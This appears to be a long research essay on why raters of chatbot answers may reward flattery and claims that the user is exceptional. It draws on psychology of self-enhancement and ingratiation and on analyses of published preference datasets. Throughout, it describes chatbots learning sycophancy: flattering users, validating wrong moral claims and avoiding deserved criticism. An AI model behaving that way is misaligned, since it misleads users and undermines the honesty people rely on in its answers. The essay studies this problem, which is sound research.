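Most people rate themselves above average on desirable traits, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. The professors in the survey that Dunning and colleagues cite are one example. Kwang and Swann estimate that roughly 70 per cent of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. Praise both pleases these people and confirms what they already believe about themselves. For example, "You notice things that most people miss" does both for someone who already thinks they are perceptive.

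Kwang and Swann argue that dozens of experiments cited as evidence for self-enhancement may instead show self-verification, because the researchers never measured participants' self-views. Chatbot ratings have the same problem. If raters choose the more flattering answer 55 per cent of the time, either theory can explain the result.

The better-than-average effect is especially relevant to uniqueness claims because both compare a person with others. Someone who thinks they reason better than 65 per cent of people will find "You reason better than most" unsurprising. "Very few people can reason like this" goes much further than their own opinion, so it praises them without confirming much of what they already believe. Researchers also dispute whether people in East Asia self-enhance as Americans do, so results from American students may not hold for raters elsewhere.

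### The desire to be different

People may also like being told they are unique because they like to feel different, apart from any praise it implies. In *Uniqueness* (1980), C. R. Snyder and Howard Fromkin argued that people need to feel somewhat different from others. In Fromkin's experiments in the early 1970s, students who believed they were extremely similar to many other people reported worse moods than students who believed they were less similar.

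Snyder and Fromkin argued that the need to feel different has a limit, because people dislike feeling so different that they seem strange or alone. They expected people to feel best when they were moderately different from others, and they developed a questionnaire to measure how much distinctiveness each person wants.

Marilynn Brewer proposed a related theory, optimal distinctiveness, in *The Social Self* (1991). She argued that people have competing needs to belong and to stand out, and can satisfy both by identifying with a distinctive group. Fans of an obscure band, for example, have each other's company and can still feel different from everyone else.

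Both theories concern distinctiveness, the part of a uniqueness claim that research on praise leaves out. They suggest that people will prefer "You're one of the few people who think this way" to "Nobody else thinks the way you do", because the first places them in a small group instead of on their own. A rater who dislikes the second may be reacting to the isolation it implies rather than the flattery.

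### Predictions for raters

A simple formula can combine the two motives. Let s be the percentage of people whom a user believes they outperform, and p the percentage that the chatbot says they outperform. Compared with a message that matches the user's own view, the appeal of a more flattering one could be

appeal = a(p − s) − b(p − s)²

Here a is the strength of self-enhancement and b is the strength of self-verification. If b is zero, more praise is always better. Otherwise, the most appealing message is a/(2b) points above the user's view of themselves, and a message more than a/b points above that view is less appealing than one that confirms it.

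Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 and b is 0.05. The ideal compliment is 10 points above the user's self-view, and any compliment more than 20 points above it has negative appeal. If a chatbot tells users that they reason better than 95 per cent of people, the appeal is +3.75 for someone who puts themselves at the 90th percentile and −15 for someone who puts themselves at the 65th. So raters with high self-views should reward uniqueness claims more than raters with low self-views do, and claims slightly above a rater's self-view should do better than extravagant ones.

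Some evidence suggests that people resist extravagant praise. Kwang and Swann cite a study in which even people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who saw them extremely positively. In the Israeli study, students rated the accuracy of scores that matched their self-views at about 79 to 90 out of 100, depending on the trait. They rated scores about 30 points above their self-views at 46, and scores about 30 points below at 31. The students were sceptical of flattery, but less so than of criticism equally far from their own view.

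This resistance should be weaker when a claim is vague enough for users to fit it to what they already believe about themselves. Vague claims that a user is unique may therefore get more votes than precise ones, even though the precise ones are more definite praise.

How quickly people rate a response should matter as well. Someone who clicks thumbs-up straight after reading a compliment may mostly be recording how it felt. If they first consider whether the compliment is accurate, the 1987 and 1990 experiments suggest that it will appeal to them less, particularly if they have a low view of themselves. But this will not remove the bias, because a rater with a high opinion of themselves can think carefully about an unwarranted compliment and still conclude that it is true.

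All these predictions concern user-raters, since a third-party rater has no self-view at stake.

### A group that the average can hide

If raters with high and low self-views react differently, their combined votes can be misleading. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters have positive self-views and choose the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent choose it 45 per cent of the time. The overall rate is

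0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45 = 55.5 per cent

That looks as if everyone mildly prefers flattery, but nearly a third of the raters are in a group that tends to dislike it. The figures are invented. The 1987 experiment supports a weaker preference for flattery among people with low self-views. The example assumes they actually dislike it, which is supported mainly by experiments where people had time to choose.

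A single reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn a score gap of about 0.22 in favour of flattery. In the idealised training described earlier, with β at 10, a chatbot that starts with a 10 per cent chance of giving the flattering answer would end with a chance of about 50 per cent for every user. If developers trained a separate chatbot on each group's votes, the chance would be about 87 per cent for the first group and 1.5 per cent for the second. The pooled chatbot would therefore flatter people with low self-views about half the time, although training on their own votes would have almost eliminated the flattery.

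## Does flattery work when it is insincere or comes from a machine?

Whether people accept a compliment may also depend on who gives it and why. It is easier to doubt praise from someone who wants something, and one might expect people to dismiss praise from a computer. Psychologists use the word "ingratiation" for attempts to gain something by making someone like you, such as by flattering them, agreeing with their opinions or doing them favours. Research on human flatterers and flattering computers mostly concerns praise, while the main experiments on chatbots that side with their users concern validation. None of this work isolates the effect of telling someone they are rare.

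### How well flattery works between people

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis of experiments on ingratiation. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. An online summary, *Political Skills which Increase Income*, lists the average effects of different tactics across Gordon's 69 studies, in standard deviations. The last column below converts each effect into the chance that a random person who used the tactic gets a better judgement than a random person who didn't, assuming judgements are normally distributed.

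| Tactic | Effect | Chance of a better judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | 0.31 | 59 per cent |
| Agreeing with the person's opinions | 0.23 | 56 per cent |
| Presenting oneself well | 0.15 | 54 per cent |
| Doing favours | 0.05 | 51 per cent |

Praise therefore did slightly better than agreement, even though most research on sycophantic chatbots has studied agreement. Flattery was also the best tactic with superiors, equals and subordinates, and its lead was largest with superiors. Flattering a superior is probably the closest match for a chatbot, which takes instructions from the person it praises.

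Someone who rates a chatbot's answer is meant to judge its performance, and ingratiation had only a small effect on judgments of performance. But a rater who picks the better of two answers gives a single verdict, and their liking for the chatbot can influence it.

*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) collects several explanations for why flattery succeeds. Compliments are pleasant, people find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and they may feel that they owe the flatterer something. Most people also think well of themselves already, so a compliment seems correct and they don't ask why the speaker gave it. This last explanation, which relies on self-verification, suggests that people who think most highly of themselves will be the least suspicious of flattery.

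### The person praised and the onlooker

Rogers and colleagues, drawing on Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), explain that people judge their flatterers kindly because they want to believe the praise. Onlookers have no such wish and are more likely to suspect the flatterer of an ulterior motive.

Rogers and colleagues studied what onlookers think of people who receive flattery. Across 13 studies with 4,612 participants in total, people who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often concluded that the leader was naive and had fallen for the flattery. They also thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. The onlookers may partly have been reacting to the favours, which, unlike a chatbot's compliment, can disadvantage other people. Still, the results suggest that onlookers easily see through flattery. The researchers add that people tend to assume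 others share their scepticism. If so, developers who read a flattering answer to somebody else's message may underestimate how much that person liked it.

The most useful numbers on this gap come from job interviews. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, combined 42 results from 18 articles on how candidates and employees try to impress the people who judge them. The candidate was rated by the interviewer in some of the interview studies and by an observer in others. The table shows the average correlation between candidates' use of each kind of tactic and the ratings they received, corrected for measurement error.

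| Tactics | Interviewer rates | Observer rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery, agreement, favours and similar | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Self-promotion and similar | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| All tactics | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Flattery and related tactics were more than twice as strongly related to ratings by the interviewers who received them as to ratings by observers. The comparison is imprecise because it rests on eight results for interviewers and four for observers. The 95 per cent confidence intervals also overlap, running from 0.09 to 0.33 for interviewers and from 0.04 to 0.13 for observers.

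The second row of the table shows a gap of the same proportions for self-promotion as for flattery. People's enjoyment of praise wouldn't explain the gap for self-promotion, since an interviewer gains no self-esteem from a candidate's boasts. Peck and Levashina suggest instead that interviewers have to ask questions, listen and judge all at once, and so find it harder to separate a candidate's efforts to impress from evidence that the candidate can do the job. That fits the experiments in which busy or hurried people chose favourable evaluators. Enjoyment of praise may well add to the effect, but these figures can't show it.

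Both explanations imply that chatbot users who rate responses should reward flattery more than third-party raters do. Users receive the compliment and are also busy with a task of their own, while third-party raters only have to read and judge.

Even a small gap between the two kinds of rater could matter after training. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.21 means that the more flattering of two candidates gets the higher rating about 57 per cent of the time, and a correlation of 0.09 means about 53 per cent. Suppose user-raters and third-party raters chose flattering chatbot answers at these rates. In the idealised training described earlier, with β at 10, a chatbot's chance of giving the flattering answer would rise from 10 per cent to 65 per cent if it learned from the users, and to 27 per cent if it learned from the third parties. Chatbot ratings may behave quite differently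 from interview ratings, but the example shows how using third-party raters could reduce flattery.

Onlookers sometimes reward flattery too. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti asked 63 Italian university students to imagine a candidate's speech in a student election. One group read a version with a sentence saying that the candidate had always valued students of their own department. A second group read the same praise addressed to philosophy students, and a third read the speech without any praise. Students rated the candidate highest when he praised their own department and lowest when he praised nobody. Ratings from the group that read praise of philosophy students fell in between and did not differ significantly from those of either other group.

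Both audiences in that experiment were students, so the onlookers may have felt included in the compliment. Cavazza and Guidetti recruited 175 students for a second experiment, in which a political candidate addressed either students or farmers. They excluded 41 participants who could not remember which group he had addressed. This time flattery improved the candidate's ratings among both the onlookers and the people he praised.

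Their explanation is that listeners attribute to a speaker the qualities the speaker sees in others, so someone who says kind things seems kind. In earlier experiments by Cavazza, a candidate who complimented a rival seemed more trustworthy, though not more competent. A third-party rater could react to a chatbot the same way. "That is a rare thing to notice about yourself" might make the chatbot seem warm, even to a rater who knows the compliment is for someone else.

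These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Rogers and colleagues. The political candidate's compliment was mild, and in the first experiment it did not make students more suspicious of his motives. The leaders in the other experiments gave their flatterers favours, which made the motive obvious. So onlookers may object to flattery mainly when they can see what the flatterer stands to gain. The compliment in the Italian experiments also praised a group. Telling one person that they stand out from everyone else leaves out every onlooker, and might irritate them more.

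### Compliments that people see through

*Political Skills which Increase Income* reports Gordon's finding that ingratiation works less well when the target notices it, but that people generally still appreciate it. Chan and Sengupta (2010), whom Rogers and colleagues cite, also concluded that insincere flattery works.

Medical Economics describes an experiment in which 55 students read an extravagantly flattering message that a shop had supposedly sent them by post. The students rated the shop more highly after reading it, although the researchers had expected them to disregard the praise because the shop obviously wanted their money. This happened both when the students had little time to think and when the researchers asked them again a few days later. If a compliment can still affect people's opinions after several days, a user who rates a whole conversation may be responding partly to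 a compliment the chatbot gave at the start.

The message worked better on students who had criticised themselves and less well on those who had practised self-affirmation. This doesn't necessarily contradict self-verification theory, because a brief bout of self-criticism isn't the same as a settled low opinion of oneself. Someone who generally thinks well of themselves but has just been reminded of a failing may want reassurance more than usual, and praise would still confirm what they normally believe. Chatbot users often write about something that has gone wrong, so many may be in that position.

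Some advertisers flatter people by telling them they are unique. A Scientific American article on manipulative compliments parodies this by opening with "Your intellect sets you apart from the rest of the population" and then offering a subscription for $9.99 a month. No experiment described here compared such a message with one that praised the reader equally strongly without setting them apart.

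*Sincere praise and flattery* compared how participants responded to sincere and insincere praise from faces on a screen. Participants noticed the difference, rating the flattering comments higher on flattery and lower on reliability. Sincere praise made them happiest and made them like the face most. Flattery came second on both measures, ahead of a control condition. The more a participant tended to seek praise, the less they preferred the sincere face over the flattering one (correlation of −0.42).

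This ranking predicts that raters choosing between an answer with an unwarranted compliment and one with no compliment will tend to choose the flattery, even if they recognize it as flattery. They would prefer deserved praise to both, but that option isn't available when someone's work is ordinary, because no truthful answer can call it rare.

### Praise from a computer

Vennemeyer and colleagues say that praise from a machine affects people's feelings, trust and evaluations even when they recognise that it is insincere. They cite as evidence an early demonstration of flattery by computers, published by Fogg and Nass in 1997, and a 2026 study by Chai and colleagues.

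*Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarises more research on computers that flatter their users. Reeves and Nass found that people who received written flattery from a computer liked the computer more, and performed better, than people who received criticism or no feedback. Johnson and Gardner found that only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery much as they would to a human's. Lee (not the Lee who ran the experiment with fictitious predictions) found that flattery improved people's general impression of a computer and their evaluation of its performance.

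Of these results, Lee's is the closest to a chatbot rating, because it includes how well people thought the machine had performed. Johnson and Gardner's is the most surprising, because flattery from a computer worked only on experienced users, when one might expect it to wear off as people learn about computers. The experiment doesn't show whether experience with chatbots makes people more or less receptive to flattery, but it is a reason not to assume that familiarity will solve the problem.

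A machine may even have an advantage over a human flatterer. One of the main reasons to doubt a compliment is that the person giving it may want something, such as a sale or a promotion. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that users generally do not think of AI praise as having a strategic motive. The company behind the chatbot may have one, though. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy if it keeps people coming back. A user who thinks of the company when reading a compliment might treat it more like the shop's mailing, although even that seems to have worked.

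### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with modern chatbots on personal conflicts. They varied validation, meaning whether the chatbot endorsed what the user had done. A chatbot can validate users with or without agreeing with them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that their actions make sense, it comforts them while disagreeing with them. The researchers did not set out to vary praise or claims that the user is exceptional.

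In the first, 804 people each read about a conflict based on posts to an internet forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose cases in which the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Participants then read an AI reply that either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum's users, and answered questions as if they were the writer. Some replies sounded human and others machine-like.

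The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Another 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not. The main results below all use 7-point scales. The first two rows give differences in average scores, and the third gives estimates from a statistical model.

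| Effect of the validating AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

In both experiments, participants rated the validating replies about 9 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the validating AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects did not depend on whether the replies sounded human, and they changed little when Cheng and colleagues accounted for participants' personalities and attitudes to AI.

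This preference appears to be about as large as the effect of human flattery. For people who discussed their own conflict, the confidence interval for the quality estimate is 0.27 to 0.66. If the two groups were of equal size, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the effect is roughly a third of a standard deviation. Gordon's average for flattery was 0.31. The two figures come from different behaviours and different kinds of judgement, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but neither is large enough to suggest that people find flattery irresistible.

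Participants in the first experiment had no personal stake in the conflict, yet they preferred the validating reply at least as much as the people who discussed their own lives did. So validation may appeal to third-party raters too. However, the participants were asked to put themselves in the writer's place, which a third-party rater might not do. They also read a single reply, while the people discussing their own lives had a long conversation, so the two results aren't a clean comparison of users with onlookers.

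These results are hard to apply to preference data for two further reasons. First, each participant saw only one kind of reply, while a rater comparing two answers might notice that one ignores the other person's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues compared the conversations and found that the validating chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Second, the alternative in the first experiment was a reply that sided against the writer, so participants may have been marking down criticism more than rewarding validation. Testing a reply that discussed the conflict without giving a verdict would help separate these two effects.

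The results are at most suggestive about claims that the user is exceptional. "You did what was right for you" is pleasant to hear and supports the user's view, but it doesn't mean that other people would have done worse. Someone might want a chatbot to take their side in an argument with a friend and still be embarrassed if it told them that few people are so emotionally mature.

### When praise backfires

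Flattery most clearly fails when people are suspicious of it. Cavazza and Guidetti describe research finding that customers place more trust in a salesperson who compliments them and are more likely to do what the salesperson wants. The effect weakens or even reverses if they suspect an ulterior motive. This seems inconsistent with the success of the shop's flattering message, which had an obvious motive. The difference may be that a customer facing a salesperson has to decide on the spot whether to give in, and so has a reason to be on guard. A chatbot user usually has no such decision to make, but may become more wary if the chatbot recommends a product or asks them to subscribe.

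Flattery also seems to do worse outside the laboratory. According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, the average effect of ingratiation in Gordon's field studies was negative. A reader of that summary suggested that ingratiation may only work at first, because people who deal with each other for years eventually notice it. Its author replied that once Gordon controlled for how transparent the ingratiation was, the difference between laboratory and field studies was no longer significant. This would mean that time matters only because it gives people more chances to see through a flatterer.

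Praise can also fail because it is excessive for what the person did, even if they suspect no motive. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that praise beyond what one would expect for someone's ability can seem patronising or insincere. If a chatbot congratulates an experienced programmer on a simple loop, the programmer may conclude that it thinks little of them, or that it can't tell good code from bad. The second conclusion would especially hurt the chatbot's ratings, because it gives the programmer a reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

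But people disagree about when praise is excessive. To check their own labels, Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, to judge whether chatbot replies contained excessive praise. The teachers' agreement with each other was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each teacher agreed less with the researchers, at 0.45 on average. If two experienced teachers often differ, the same compliment will probably win votes from some raters and lose them from others.

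Repetition may especially weaken claims that a user is unique. A user who reads "Very few people ever see this about themselves" once has no obvious reason to doubt that it applies to them in particular. If the chatbot says something similar in every conversation, they can work out that it would say it to anyone. A third-party rater who sees the same compliment in answers to twenty different people can work this out within an hour, but a user may take weeks. Votes on single answers would fully reflect users' pleasure at the first compliments, while their irritation would come later and be spread over answers that are no more flattering than the early ones.

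## What do existing preference datasets show?

Several companies and research groups have published large sets of preference pairs, so anyone can check what the answers raters preferred have in common. Most analyses of these datasets examine agreement with the user, and a few examine tone. None of the analyses described here labels answers that call the user exceptional, so they give only indirect evidence about whether raters reward such answers.

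### Matching the user's beliefs

In an early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers, acting as users, chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Each comparison scored +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were about equal.

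Sharma and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to raters' choices:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Here the φs are the comparisons and the αs are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores split into 23 parts. The Bayesian analysis started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero, then updated the weights using the data. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

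Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. This held when Sharma and colleagues left out parts of the data or individual features, although sounding authoritative mattered more in some of these checks. The effects were modest, with a single feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 per cent. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

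The list of features included friendly, empathetic, motivating and optimistic, but not praise of the user. A sentence such as "Very few people ever see this about themselves" could make an answer seem both friendlier and more motivating, so any effect it had would be spread over the weights of several features.

*ELEPHANT* defined sycophancy more broadly, as excessive protection of a person's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image someone wants others to accept. Its measures include emotional validation, vague advice and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. In four preference datasets, chosen answers had higher rates of such behaviour than rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as significant but small. Small differences can easily be significant in datasets of this kind. With 20,000 chosen and 20,000 rejected answers, for example,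 a difference of one percentage point is about two standard errors. Flattery fits *ELEPHANT*'s definition because it affirms someone's self-image, but none of the benchmark's measures is specifically about praise.

### Margins and ties

Neither analysis separated users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did so in three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a message, read two answers, usually from different models, and vote. For Community Alignment, raters in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, 41,783 in total.

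A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then graded how each answer treated the user's claims, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, with clarifying questions and neutral replies in between. The win-loss margin is how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable answer chosen, without ties |
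| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

When ties are excluded, raters in HH-RLHF and voters in Chatbot Arena favour agreement equally. The margin is larger in HH-RLHF only because Chatbot Arena has more pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. The same votes also suggest a weaker preference when reported as "a margin of 8.6 points" than as "the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time".

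The margin better summarises a whole dataset, because it includes the many pairs in which agreement could not have decided the vote. The share without ties is closer to what a reward model would learn about agreement, since a tied pair contains no information about it. The 59 per cent share in HH-RLHF corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36, and the 52 per cent share in Community Alignment to about 0.1. In the idealised training described earlier, with β at 10, a chatbot that starts with a 10 per cent chance of giving the more agreeable answer would end at about 79 per cent with the HH-RLHF gap and 23 per cent with the Community Alignment gap. This assumes that the reward model learns the whole gap as a reward for agreement, which it might not.

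Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other language models. The margin stayed positive in every dataset, from +7.1 to +10.6 in HH-RLHF, +8.6 to +10.2 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 to +3.4 in Community Alignment. But any two graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the two were tied, for only 54 to 61 per cent of pairs. If their mistakes are random, they pull the results towards 50 per cent, and raters' real preference is somewhat stronger than the table suggests. But the mistakes may not be random, since a grader might, for instance, tend to rate a well-written answer as more agreeable.

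### When the user is wrong

Here are the margins for several kinds of claim, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
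| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement seems justified, because raters favoured agreement by a large margin when the user's claim was valid and by a small margin when it was an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong. In Community Alignment, raters leaned slightly against agreement with wrong moral claims.

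Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted cases in which an answer agreed when it should have objected, or objected when it should have agreed. When exactly one of the two answers wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose that answer 55 per cent of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58 per cent in HH-RLHF and 50 per cent in Community Alignment, again leaving out ties. When exactly one wrongly challenged the user, they chose it only 26, 41 and 39 per cent of the time. So raters in all three datasets disliked undeserved criticism, and in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment they disliked it more than they liked undeserved agreement. A model trained on their votes could therefore become less critical even if no rater wanted flattery.

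The margin also varied with the user's attitude. The grader labelled users as having low openness when they were defensive or seemed to want validation, and high openness when they invited criticism. For claims that nobody could verify, such as a complaint about one's boss, the margin in Chatbot Arena was +17.2 for users with low openness and +5.3 for users with high openness. When users with high openness made an invalid claim, the margin was −3.5, so they slightly preferred being corrected. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so the users who seemed to want validation were also rewarding it. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers acted as users, the margin for unverifiable claims was smaller for low openness (+5.6) than for high openness (+8.4).

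### What people say about themselves

The results closest to uniqueness claims concern users' beliefs about themselves. When these beliefs were unsupported, raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer by 7.7 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported no figure for HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena because each had too few such cases.

The category covers users' beliefs about themselves that are too low as well as too high. If a user writes "I'm not clever enough to learn statistics" and the chatbot replies "You clearly are, and your question proves it," the reply flatters the user but counts as disagreement. A negative margin could therefore mean that raters rejected flattery, preferred reassurance, or some of both. Self-verification and self-enhancement theory make opposite predictions about users who think badly of themselves, so it would be useful to separate beliefs that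 are too low from those that are too high.

The figure is also uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results only for groups with more than 100 comparisons, and this group may not be much larger. If there were 300 comparisons and 45 per cent were not ties, the standard error would be about 4 points. The true uncertainty is greater because each choice among four answers yields three comparisons, which are not independent.

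In a separate breakdown for raters in the United States, the margin for contested claims about oneself was −14.2 points. That is the most negative of the breakdown's 16 results, so some of it may be luck. Its 267 comparisons come from only 89 choices, and the margin is roughly two to three standard errors from zero, depending on how closely the comparisons within each choice are related. For claims about oneself that nobody could verify, the margin was +0.3 points across 1,176 comparisons. This suggests that, when people talk about their own feelings and experiences, these raters neither reward nor punish an answer for agreeing.

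Researchers could learn more from the other two datasets. About 13 per cent of the examples in HH-RLHF (roughly 2,400) and 10 per cent of those in Chatbot Arena (roughly 1,250) involve some belief about oneself. Most of them evidently concern claims outside the "unsupported" category, but researchers could still use them to check whether raters who favour agreement in general also favour it on this topic.

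None of these margins measures unprompted praise. The grader identifies claims the user has made and scores how the answer treats them. In the earlier example, a user says they put off work because they are "avoiding the feeling of being bad at it". One answer calls this a useful thing to notice and the other calls it rare. Both accept the explanation, so they should get the same score and count as a tie. The grader would pick up a uniqueness claim only if the user made it first, for example by writing "I think I'm more self-aware than most people." The ties in the table could therefore include many pairs in which a compliment influenced raters, and these scores would not show it.

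### Looking for features without choosing them first

All these researchers decided in advance what to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find the features. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which are for features that vary between the two answers, from the preferences its raters express, which predict which answer wins.

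The method first converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder is trained to describe the difference using only a few features at a time. The network has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 then reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of that feature, which another model checks on new pairs. Finally, the method estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, allowing for the length of the two answers.

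They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. No feature in their full lists mentions praise of the user or claims that the user is unusual. These come closest:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses affirmation or good wishes | 0 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives substantive advice, not brief enthusiastic affirmation | +6 | 23% |
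| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| PRISM | Offers generic emotional support, not actionable advice | +7 | 11% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and well-being | −5 | 10% |
| Chatbot Arena | Leaves out pleasantries and commentary | +5 | 14% |

The Reddit data consist of comments and upvotes, and PRISM is a set of conversations and ratings from participants in many countries. Encouragement helped on Reddit and emotional support helped in PRISM, but friendly affirmation made no difference in HH-RLHF, and leaving out pleasantries seemed to help slightly in Chatbot Arena. Most of these features also combine two things. For example, an answer with brief enthusiastic affirmation may lose because it lacks advice, and raters might have liked the same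 enthusiasm if it came with good advice.

Raters may still care about praise even though no praise feature appeared. With only 32 features for each dataset, the network mainly captures the differences that explain the most, such as whether an answer uses lists or refuses the request. But it did find some features that occur in only 1 or 2 per cent of pairs, so a common and distinctive kind of compliment could have appeared too. More likely, the answers rarely differed in whether they called the user exceptional, or the network grouped such claims with other warm language. The features also leave much of HH-RLHF unexplained, achieving only 30 per cent of a reward model's improvement over chance there, compared with 93 per cent in Chatbot Arena.

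The datasets' age may be part of the reason. HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and PRISM from late 2023, so neither contains answers from more recent chatbots. If older models seldom told users they were exceptional, the votes on their answers contain little evidence of how people react to being told so.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one, Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain raters' choices. It tended to produce broad principles, such as answering directly and with specifics, so such a method seems even less likely than theirs to isolate one kind of compliment.

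### Warm and neutral answers

Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or clearly critical) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic, highly encouraging or very cheerful). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative.

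The first of these figures is higher than the 59 per cent for agreement in the same dataset, which suggests that warmth may matter at least as much as taking the user's side. But these win rates aren't adjusted for the quality of the answers, and Arena notes that better models may simply be more cheerful. Arena also fitted a statistical model that included tone, emojis and formatting together. After this adjustment, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell in the rankings and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Arena reports that a positive tone still had a strong effect when it left formatting out of the statistical model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if cheerful answers also have more headings and lists, leaving out formatting means that its effect is attributed to tone.

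Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. So voters seem to reward a chatbot for giving them the emotional reaction they asked for, even if it is unpleasant.

An answer that tells the user they are exceptional would usually count as positive or very positive in this scheme. So would "Great, let's get started!", which says nothing about the user. The preference for warmth might therefore come entirely from enthusiasm that isn't about the user. That preference is also in some tension with Movva and colleagues' finding that leaving out pleasantries slightly helps in Chatbot Arena. The two analyses used different samples, and only Movva and colleagues controlled for length in that comparison, so enthusiastic answers in the other analysis may have won partly because they were longer.

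### What people say they want

What people say about flattery might not predict how they vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what people say they value with how they rate answers. PRISM's 1,396 participants first rated how important various qualities were to them in an AI model, then rated answers from 21 models in several conversations. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of the qualities and 29,347 answers, comparing only answers to the same message.

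The survey did not ask about length, formatting or refusals, yet these were at least as strongly related to ratings as text features designed to capture the qualities it did ask about. People who said a quality mattered to them tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the corresponding text features. Their stated priorities were sincere enough, but described the impression an answer made rather than its wording.

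Someone could truthfully say they value accuracy over flattery and still reward a flattering answer, if the compliment makes the whole answer seem more perceptive. In the survey, participants rated the importance of helpfulness and factual accuracy at about 90 out of 100 on average, and fit with their own values at 54. When they later explained why they had chosen particular answers, the score for values rose to 67, while the scores for the other six qualities fell. Their priorities may not have changed, since many conversations were about values or controversial topics, and participants could skip the question when it didn't apply.

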